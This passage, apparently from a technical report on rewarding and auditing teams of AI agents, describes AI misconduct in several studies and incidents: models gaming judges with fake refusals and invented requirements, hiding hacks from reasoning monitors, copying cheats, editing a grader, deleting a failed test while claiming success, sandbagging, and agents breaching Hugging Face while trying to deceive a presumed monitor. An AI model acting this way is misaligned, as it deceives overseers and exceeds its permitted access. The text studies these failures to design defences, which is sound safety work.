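The judge's average score keeps rising, but the share of accurate reports triples and then falls most of the way back. Anyone who looks only at the judge's scores will prefer the heavily trained model. To find the right stopping point, the company needs people to grade a few reports at regular intervals during training.

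### Rubrics as rewards

When programs can't fully check the work, the reward can be a judge's score on a weighted rubric. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) credits Gunjal and colleagues, among others, with introducing this method in 2025 and showing that it made training more robust.

Masters and colleagues also define when a rubric is good enough to replace the customer's own judgment. It has to rank any two outputs that the team actually produces in the same order as the customer would, though its scores can differ from the customer's. Training can break this match because it changes what the team produces. For example, the criterion "gives the finance team a specific action" may rank today's reports correctly. After training, the model may attach "Hold these invoices until 3 May" to every difference, including those that need no action, and the rubric will rank the padded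 reports first.

ARCANE avoids part of this problem by training a manager agent instead of the workers. The manager asks the customer a few questions and then writes a rubric, which the workers receive as instructions. Only the manager's training uses the scores, with deductions for asking too many questions or writing criteria that take a lot of resources to check. A flawed rubric can still spoil one job, but it doesn't change how the workers behave on later ones.

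Training workers on rubric scores can go badly wrong. In the medical experiment in the previous section, the model's score rose on the kind of criteria it trained on but halved on the physicians' criteria.

### Models that learned to fool a judge

A stronger judge might seem to be the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score with judges that give a score immediately. The experiment had four steps:

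1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.
3. Each small judge supplied the rewards for training small chat models.
4. The gold-standard judge scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

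By the end of training, most of the chat models got nearly full marks from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the gold-standard judge were very different. The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the gold-standard judge before the small judge was used for training. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance, and a score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement | Chat models' gold-standard scores |
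|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Similar |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Similar |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Rubrics improved the judges' agreement with the gold standard but didn't change the outcome. The first judge in the table agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but training against that first judge failed. The error rates the billing team measured on 300 modules are therefore weak evidence of how well its judge would work in training.

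The success of the reasoning judges was also misleading. Gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these models, which they had trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. In one case, a user asked for 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused and cited a platform policy. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The gold-standard judge gave such answers high scores, and it still missed the trick after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

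The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Liu and colleagues tested two models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, one with a reasoning judge that scored answers individually and the other with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers.

| Requests | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons | Gemini 2.5 | o3 |
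|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 89.6 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Hard prompts | 39.1 | 86.2 | 55.9 | 86.8 |

The second model had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

The two other starting models didn't do as well on this benchmark, and all the judges are now old, so newer ones may resist these particular tricks. But a small model found the tricks by trial and error against judges of about its own size or smaller, and they then worked on much stronger judges. A second language model is therefore a poor safeguard on its own. The veto rule would do better here, because a program that looks for an entry on each of the 14 known differences would give 0 to any migration report that consisted of a refusal, whatever score the judge gave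 it. People should also read the highest-scoring reports, since any successful trick will be among them.

### A critic that has to be right

In the previous section, a judge that rejected a module had to name an input on which the module went wrong, so that a program could test the objection. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for training. One language model, the generator, does the work, and another, the critic, names one error the work probably contains. An external tool, the validator, then checks whether the error is real.

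In the billing port, the critic might read the new sales tax module and propose a foreign-currency refund of €40. A program runs the old and new modules on that refund. If the outputs differ, the critic earns 1 and the worker earns 0. If they match, the rewards are reversed. Training then updates both models.

Let R(y, c) be 1 if module y meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The module is correct only if it meets every criterion:

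correct(y) = the minimum of R(y, c) over all c

Nobody can test every possible invoice, but a single failure brings the minimum down to 0, so the critic only has to find one. If the validator is sound, false rejects are rare because a mistaken objection doesn't lower the worker's reward. False accepts depend on the critic, because a faulty module still earns 1 if the critic doesn't find a failure.

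Wu and colleagues first tried the method on short biographies, where the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. The reward model is trained to predict an overall quality score.

| Training method | Correct share of facts | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | None |
| Reward model | 72% | None |
| Check every fact | 87% | 438,949 |
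| RLAC | 89% | 76,800 |

RLAC's gains on programming problems were small. It raised one model's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran every available test. But RLAC used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it in the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%, because the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%.

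In the biography experiment, the smaller Qwen3-4B wrote less with a frozen critic than with one that kept learning. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts and 3.8 wrong ones with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 and 4.8 with the other. The share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic, so anyone checking only that share would have missed the problem. A worker in the billing port could similarly leave the less common kinds of invoice out of its report.

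The validator matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below the untrained model's. The method therefore suits the modules, where the old system can settle almost any objection, much better than it suits judging whether a report is clear.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

A worker that plans to cheat often writes the plan down in its reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a model monitoring o3-mini could detect reward hacking far better if it read o3-mini's reasoning than if it saw only the actions and outputs. Lowering the reward whenever the reasoning revealed a cheat produced better-behaved agents under light training, but under heavier training the agents learned to hide their intentions and went on cheating.

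Google later did something similar by accident. In a small training run, separate from its production models, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
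- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also increased by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

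In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from only one small pair of runs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

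The billing company could easily make the same mistake, because judges are more accurate when they have the transcript, and the transcript usually contains the reasoning. So in training, a program should remove the reasoning and pass the judge only the tool calls, their outputs and the deliverable. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings go to people and not into the reward.

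The company can also look for unwanted pressure before it trains. It takes several attempts at the same task and compares the average reward of attempts with and without some trait. If reports that admit a failed test average 0.6 and reports that leave it out average 0.7, training will favour leaving it out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for such measurements that breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it.

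### Dividing the credit among three agents

All these rewards are designed for work done by one model. When a team shares a job, the trainer also has to decide how much credit each agent gets for the result.

Suppose three agents in a training exercise look for differences between the old and new billing systems. The exercise's designers already know all 14 differences. The team earns a point for each real difference on its combined list and loses a point for each invented one.

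- Agent A lists 8 real differences.
- Agent B lists 6 real differences, 5 of which A also lists.
- Agent C lists 1 real difference that nobody else found and 2 that don't exist.

Together they list 10 real differences and 2 invented ones, so the team scores 8. The trainer could give that score to all three agents, score each agent's own list, or use counterfactual credit:

credit for an agent = team score − team score without that agent

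| Agent | Shared reward | Own score | Team score without the agent | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 8 | −1 | 9 | −1 |

The shared reward counts C's inventions as a success, and it becomes less informative about each agent as the team grows. If the team score is an average of independent results with equal variance, the correlation between one agent's result and the team's score is 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of agents. The correlation is 0.58 for three agents and 0.07 for 200. With 200 agents, training on the shared score would need roughly 200 times as many runs to learn as much about one agent as training on that agent's own result.

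Scoring each list separately fixes both problems, but it gives A and B full credit for finding the same five differences. Each would do best to list the easiest differences and would have no reason to look where the other hadn't. Separate scoring also rewards a worker that speeds up its own module by making the other workers' modules harder to connect.

Counterfactual credit rewards B only for what it added, but it gives nobody credit for the five differences that A and B both found. If their lists were identical, both would earn 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. It splits credit for the shared discoveries equally and gives A 5.5, B 3.5 and C −1, which add up to the team's 8. But it needs a score for every possible combination of agents. Three agents have 8 combinations, but 200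 agents have far too many to score, so a program would have to estimate the value from a sample.

In the example, a program can work out the team's score without a given agent by deleting that agent's list. When agents build on each other's work, the trainer has to run the job again without that agent. For a team of 200 workers, this takes 201 runs, one with the whole team and one without each worker, and more if the results vary by chance.

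The trainer also has to decide what "without that agent" means. If the old tax module replaces the worker's new one, every balance matches, and the worker can never earn more than 0. If nothing replaces the new module, every invoice fails, and even a poor module earns a lot of credit.

Changing the size of the team may be more useful than adjusting the rewards. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) studies a designer who chooses both the number of agents and their rewards. Ray proves that the best team size depends on the environment but the best rewards don't, even when a supervisory agent manages the team. Ray also finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers rather than the weakest. These theorems are about idealised agents and don't show how a trained language model responds to a reward.

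### A score for every step

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, avoid the repeated runs by having a judge, which they call a coach, give a score from 0 to 10 after each action. The coach bases the score on the agent's role, what the agent knew, what it did and what its tools returned. A team that fails its task can still learn from the score for each action, whereas a shared reward would give it a single 0.

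One of the teams did data-science tasks in three stages. A data engineer prepared the files, a modeler trained a statistical model on them, and an analyst used that model to make predictions. All three agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B and trained separately, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach. If the modeler stops because a file is missing, the coach is supposed to give the low score to the data engineer, which should have saved the file. Counterfactual credit wouldn't help here, because the team scores 0 with or without any one of the agents.

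In another test, a three-agent team improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on one set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The data-science team attempted six new tasks, with 24 runs at each stage. The table shows how many runs succeeded. The answer is a category in classification tasks and a number in regression tasks.

| Task type | Untrained | After 11 passes through the training tasks | After 21 passes |
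|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (16 runs) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression (8 runs) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All (24 runs) | 12 | 16 | 14 |

Li and colleagues report an improvement of 16.7 percentage points, or four more successful runs. They trained each team once and reported its best checkpoint, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are. Their results show that training with a coach can work. But they compared the trained teams with untrained ones rather than with teams trained on a shared reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from scoring every step.

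Li and colleagues noticed that the coach scored regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than classification work, depending on the agent and the stage of training. They suspect that the agents exploited this bias and neglected classification. The evidence is weak, since the number of successful classification runs fell by only two between the two later measurements. The agents also couldn't choose their tasks, so they couldn't have exploited a fixed bonus for every regression task. The explanation works only if the bias also changed which approach to a given task scored best.

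The coach couldn't detect the imbalance because it had no record of its earlier scores, but a program with access to those scores can. In the billing port, the program could compare the coach's average score for each kind of module with the share of those modules that pass the tests. If tax modules average two points higher than invoice modules but pass no more often, the coach is probably biased towards tax modules.

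### Blaming the right agent

A coach is useful for training only if it usually blames the right agent. Li and colleagues give examples of a coach doing this but don't report an error rate.

The billing company can measure the error rate itself. It takes 100 successful runs, inserts a fault into one agent's output in each, and lets the rest of the team continue from there. The company then knows which agent and step caused each failure, and can count how often the coach names each correctly. It should count the two separately, because a coach that reliably finds the right agent may still pick the wrong one of that agent's 80 tool calls. Per-action training would then punish a harmless step.

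Which agents the coach wrongly blames matters as much as how often it is wrong. Suppose it names the right agent in 60 of the 100 runs. If it blames the wrong agents at random in the other 40, the mistakes mostly add noise, and training still pushes in the right direction. If it blames the agent that reported the problem in 30 of those 40, training teaches agents not to report problems. A modeler that loses points for reporting a missing file can earn more by inventing the data. To prevent this, a program could confirm that the file is missing and cancel any deduction for the agent that reported it.

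Programs can also do much of the attribution. If the orchestrator records which agent has to produce each file, a program can look up the agent responsible for a missing one. In a port, the old modules still work, so when the month-end balances are wrong, a program can restore the old versions of half the modules and run the month again. If the balances match, the fault is in the half it restored; otherwise it is in the other half. For a single fault among 2,000 modules, 11 runs are enough to find the module, and the program can then look up the worker in the orchestrator's records. Several faults take more runs, and if a fault appears only when two new modules work together, the search may lead to either one. Those cases are worth giving to a coach or a person.

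## Keeping cheating from spreading between agents

A false accept during training teaches a model to cheat by rewarding the cheating. Cheating can also spread through a team of agents without training, because other agents read the accepted work and copy it.

Suppose each worker in the billing port reads ten randomly chosen accepted modules before starting a new one. The tests accepted 1,432 modules, and six of them are cheats that look up stored totals. Each worker has a 4% chance of seeing a cheat, so about eight of the 200 workers will see one. If seven of them copy the cheat they saw, the team has 13 cheats, and the next round of workers is more likely to come across one.

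### After one accepted cheat

Vaid measured this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got one of the impossible programming tasks from Zhong and colleagues, whose visible tests contained one wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

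In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. A program marked each piece of code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The table combines results from several experiments with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
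| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

The 33% came mostly from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

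A single accepted cheat in the record made other models cheat much more often too. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without one and 86% with one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for duplicated text would not have found the copying.

### Why rejecting the cheat isn't enough

In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

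Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with a language-model reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, a false-accept rate of 0.6%. But workers then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated. The reviewer might catch most of the new cheats too, but each one wastes an attempt and is another chance for a false accept.

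Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the accepted label as a sign that the team tolerates cheating, or they may learn from the cheat how to pass a test that correct code fails.

Several results support the explanation that agents copy cheats because they treat cheating as permitted. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it as accepted, and the sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when there was no cheat to copy. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause. Vaid looked inside the small model Llama-3.1-8B for signs that it treated cheating as permitted, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). The model averaged 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with the same cheat unlabelled, but the margins of error overlap, so this is weak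 evidence.

Seeing how to cheat must also matter, because most agents copied a cheat that an automatic check had rejected. Among agents working alone, showing an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and saying that it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. So besides correcting the labels, the team has to keep cheating code out of agents' view.

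Even honest failures led to some cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Perhaps they inferred from the failures that honest code couldn't pass. When a note told agents about the faulty test, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat about half as often (44% of the time, down from 86%), but gpt-5.6-luna still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%.

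### Warnings, fresh agents and large networks

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was labelled as accepted. When the record showed one cheater and had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat and to 2 with two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about one labelled as accepted.

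Starting a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record were given a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

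To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, so cheating doesn't always carry over.

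These rates probably overstate what would happen in a typical project. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass. In the billing port, most modules have an honest solution that passes.

### Different models, conflicting results

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases. It never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time, though 0 in 84 is still compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 4%. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. All the OpenAI models tested and two small open models became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

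In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a very different order. They trained small open models until the models exploited weaknesses in a test program, then gave the resulting code to other agents as examples. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it used a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

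The table shows results with ten examples from one of the trained models. The last column covers only tasks where an agent's first attempt failed. The agent then got the error messages and could try again.

| Model | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
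| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

Anyone who tested only first attempts would have concluded that GPT-5.5 doesn't copy cheats.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested copying in different models and with different kinds of cheats. Vaid's agents saw a cheat for the same impossible problem, while the agents in the other study saw tricks from other tasks. Neither study supports a general ranking of developers. The billing team should test its own worker model by planting a cheat in a trial record, and should include retries in the test.

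Cheating also spread through plans. When a model trained to cheat wrote plans for honest coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on up to 13.5% of problems and Llama-3.3-70B on up to 41%. With an honest planner, neither cheated at all on a single attempt. Several orchestrators also gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because it had a better record of passing the tests.

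### When cheating grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to spread. Suppose each worker sees k accepted submissions, and a small share x of all accepted submissions are cheats. The chance that a worker sees one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that a worker who sees one cheat then submits a cheat that passes, and let u be the chance that a worker passes without having seen any cheats. The share of cheats in the next round is then about kxθ ÷ u, so each round multiplies it by:

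R = kθ ÷ u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if R is above 1. In the billing port, suppose each worker sees five accepted modules and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat:

| Modules | Workers that pass honestly (u) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.71 |
| Hard | 20% | 2.5 |
| Hard, with one example instead of five | 20% | 0.5 |

Hard modules have fewer honest passes, so cheats make up a larger share of the accepted examples. On an impossible task, every accepted example is a cheat because no honest pass exists.

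The formula assumes that workers see random examples and that their behaviour doesn't change over time. It may understate the danger, because cheats can become more convincing as agents pass them on. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, agents increasingly added comments justifying the trick, and cheating grew after the original cheater had left.

### The Hugging Face incident

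In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each had to exploit a specified flaw in a test program and retrieve a secret string as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from messages and transcripts.

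OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to leave a request for help. Other agents found it and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

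Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified flaw, so they spent days trying to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Both motives were common. A model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

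Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". That looks like the copying in Vaid's experiments, but Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to persuade than other agents. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, and an earlier unauthorised board had existed during part of the main model's training.

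### What each layer of checking missed

Several safeguards could have prevented or limited the attack:

| Layer | What it missed |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Many tasks were impossible, and agents still got large budgets for them. |
| Isolation | Agents had no direct link to each other or the internet, but they could all write to the same software service. |
| Scoring | The program didn't check how an agent got the secret string. |
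| Safeguards for public products | OpenAI ran the tests without them. It later found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | It concentrated on coding agents used by staff, not on research runs. |
| Security alerts | On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the on-call team let the run continue. |
| Other agents | None of them tried to alert a person. |

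The impossible tasks seem to have been especially important. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to use the board.

The benchmark's creators estimate that an even higher share of the tasks, 30 to 40%, is impossible. If they are right, the scoring had already accepted answers to at least 70 impossible tasks, which models had produced without solving the tasks as written.

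*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings about its agents. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software service. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

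OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed cheating openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

### Designing the billing team's record

The evidence suggests several changes to how the billing team assigns tasks and shares work.

**Removing impossible tasks** takes away the strongest motive for cheating and stops workers from spending large budgets on tasks they can't finish. Running the tests on the old modules before the port starts should reveal many of these tasks. If three different workers later fail the same task, the orchestrator should stop assigning it until someone has looked at the test.

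**Workers should be rewarded for reporting faulty tests.** All of Vaid's agents could write "ABORT", but many cheated anyway, so the option alone isn't enough. A worker should get the same credit for a confirmed report as for a finished module, and none for a mistaken one. A program can often confirm the report by running the old module on the disputed input. Nobody has tested whether this reward reduces copying. Agents also need a way to send reports to someone who can act on them. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents considered telling a person but saw no way to do it.

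**A module should stay out of the shared record until it has passed the hidden tests and the judge's review.** Vaid recommends waiting for hidden tests before labelling code as accepted. The instructions shouldn't say that passing the visible tests is enough, because saying so led agents to cheat even without an example.

**Workers shouldn't see rejected cheats.** Only the auditors need a copy. Hiding the cheats from workers removes both the example and any suggestion that others are cheating, but Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops cheating from spreading. Workers may also repeat each other's honest mistakes. The record can instead contain facts that a program has confirmed, such as "the old system rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent".

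**A cheat that gets through needs a quick response.** 68% of agents copied an accepted cheat even after it was marked as reversed, so the merging program should delete the module from the record, warn all the workers in the team chat and look up which workers opened it. The orchestrator can then replace those workers with new agents. The new agents should get the assignment, the code so far (if it passes a review) and the test results, but not the old agents' free-form notes. Notes passed on little cheating in Vaid's experiment, but in the Hugging Face incident one agent gave a file of its research on cheating to a successor, which then organised much of the later work.

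**Workers should have limited read and write access.** A worker needs to see only the modules that its own module calls, and restricting it to those lowers k in the formula. Apart from the official record and chat, it also shouldn't be able to write to any service that other workers can read, including software installers, caches and test logs. These limits will cause some duplicated work, so the team could relax them for ordinary modules and keep them for hard ones, where honest examples are scarce.

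**Reviewers should judge code without the visible test result.** In the study by Hu and colleagues, most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew the code had passed the weak tests. The billing team's judge should therefore grade each module without that information. The orchestrator should also use hidden test results to decide which workers get more tasks, or it may favour the ones that cheat.

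## Auditing the logs and spending human attention

A module can pass its tests and satisfy the judge even though the agent that wrote it cheated. The agent may have found the folder of hidden invoices or deleted a test it couldn't pass. The transcript often shows this even when the finished module doesn't, so an audit checks the transcripts after the agents finish.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a case from real use. An agent had to convert a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and told the user that it had converted the tests. The code compiled, and running the remaining tests would not have revealed the deletion.

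Suppose the billing team keeps one transcript per module. RuVerBench's annotators took about 12 minutes per item, and at that pace reading 2,000 transcripts would take 400 hours. So a language model, here called the auditor, reads all of them first, and people read what it flags.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of the transcripts contain cheating. The auditor catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

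| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Clean | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 119 | 1,881 | 2,000 |

Only about one alarm in six is real, because there are 99 clean transcripts for every one with cheating. If p is the share of transcripts with cheating, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

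| Transcripts with cheating | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 286 | 69% |
| 1% | 119 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 102 | 2% |

As the workers become more honest, the people who check alarms therefore find less and less.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because the auditor already catches nearly every cheat. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce false alarms from 99 to 20. The usual way is to raise the score at which the auditor flags a transcript, which also lets some cheats through. If the detection rate fell to 80%, people would read 36 flagged transcripts instead of 119 and find 16 cheats instead of 20.

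### The Hall and Thompson pilot

The 98% and 5% in this example are close to what researchers have measured. Those measurements used transcripts from MALT, a collection that METR (2025) published to test auditors. It has 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks, including 103 in which a model cheated without being prompted to. People checked 1,014 of the clean transcripts. METR presumed that another 8,229 were clean and estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong.

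MALT also covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. METR found no serious natural examples, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71 to 81%.

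In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

Other cheats were just as obvious and still went undetected. In METR's original test, an agent told to speed up a piece of code instead replaced the computer's clock with one that ran 1,000 times too slowly. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations".

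The detection rates are less certain than they look. GPT-5 was also METR's best auditor in 2025, when the best detection rate for reward hacking was 87%, not 98%. METR made only part of MALT public, so the two tests may have used different transcripts. Both tests also had few natural examples. The sandbagging figure is even less certain, because a model that hides its ability without being told to may do so more subtly than one instructed to. METR warns that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript.

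According to OpenTools, the pilot's auditors produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor that flags 98% of transcripts with misbehaviour and 5% of those without it would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. In the billing port, with misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, the same auditor would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

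Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors can't feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. This holds when misbehaviour is fairly common, but when it is rare, false alarms make the estimate unreliable too.

### From the flagged share to the true share

The auditor flagged 5.95% of the transcripts, but only 1% contained cheating. A team that knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them with the formula used earlier for pass rates, rewritten for alarms:

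true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the billing port, the formula gives (0.0595 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05), or 1.0%. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied this correction to security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for agents. The detector flagged 26.1% of the skills. It caught 82.5% of the flawed skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the sound ones, so the corrected rate was 26.5%. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out, as they did for the port's pass rate.

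At 1%, the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Real false-alarm rate | Estimate when 5.95% are flagged | Estimate when 23.6% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% | 20.9% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 6% | Below zero | 19.1% |

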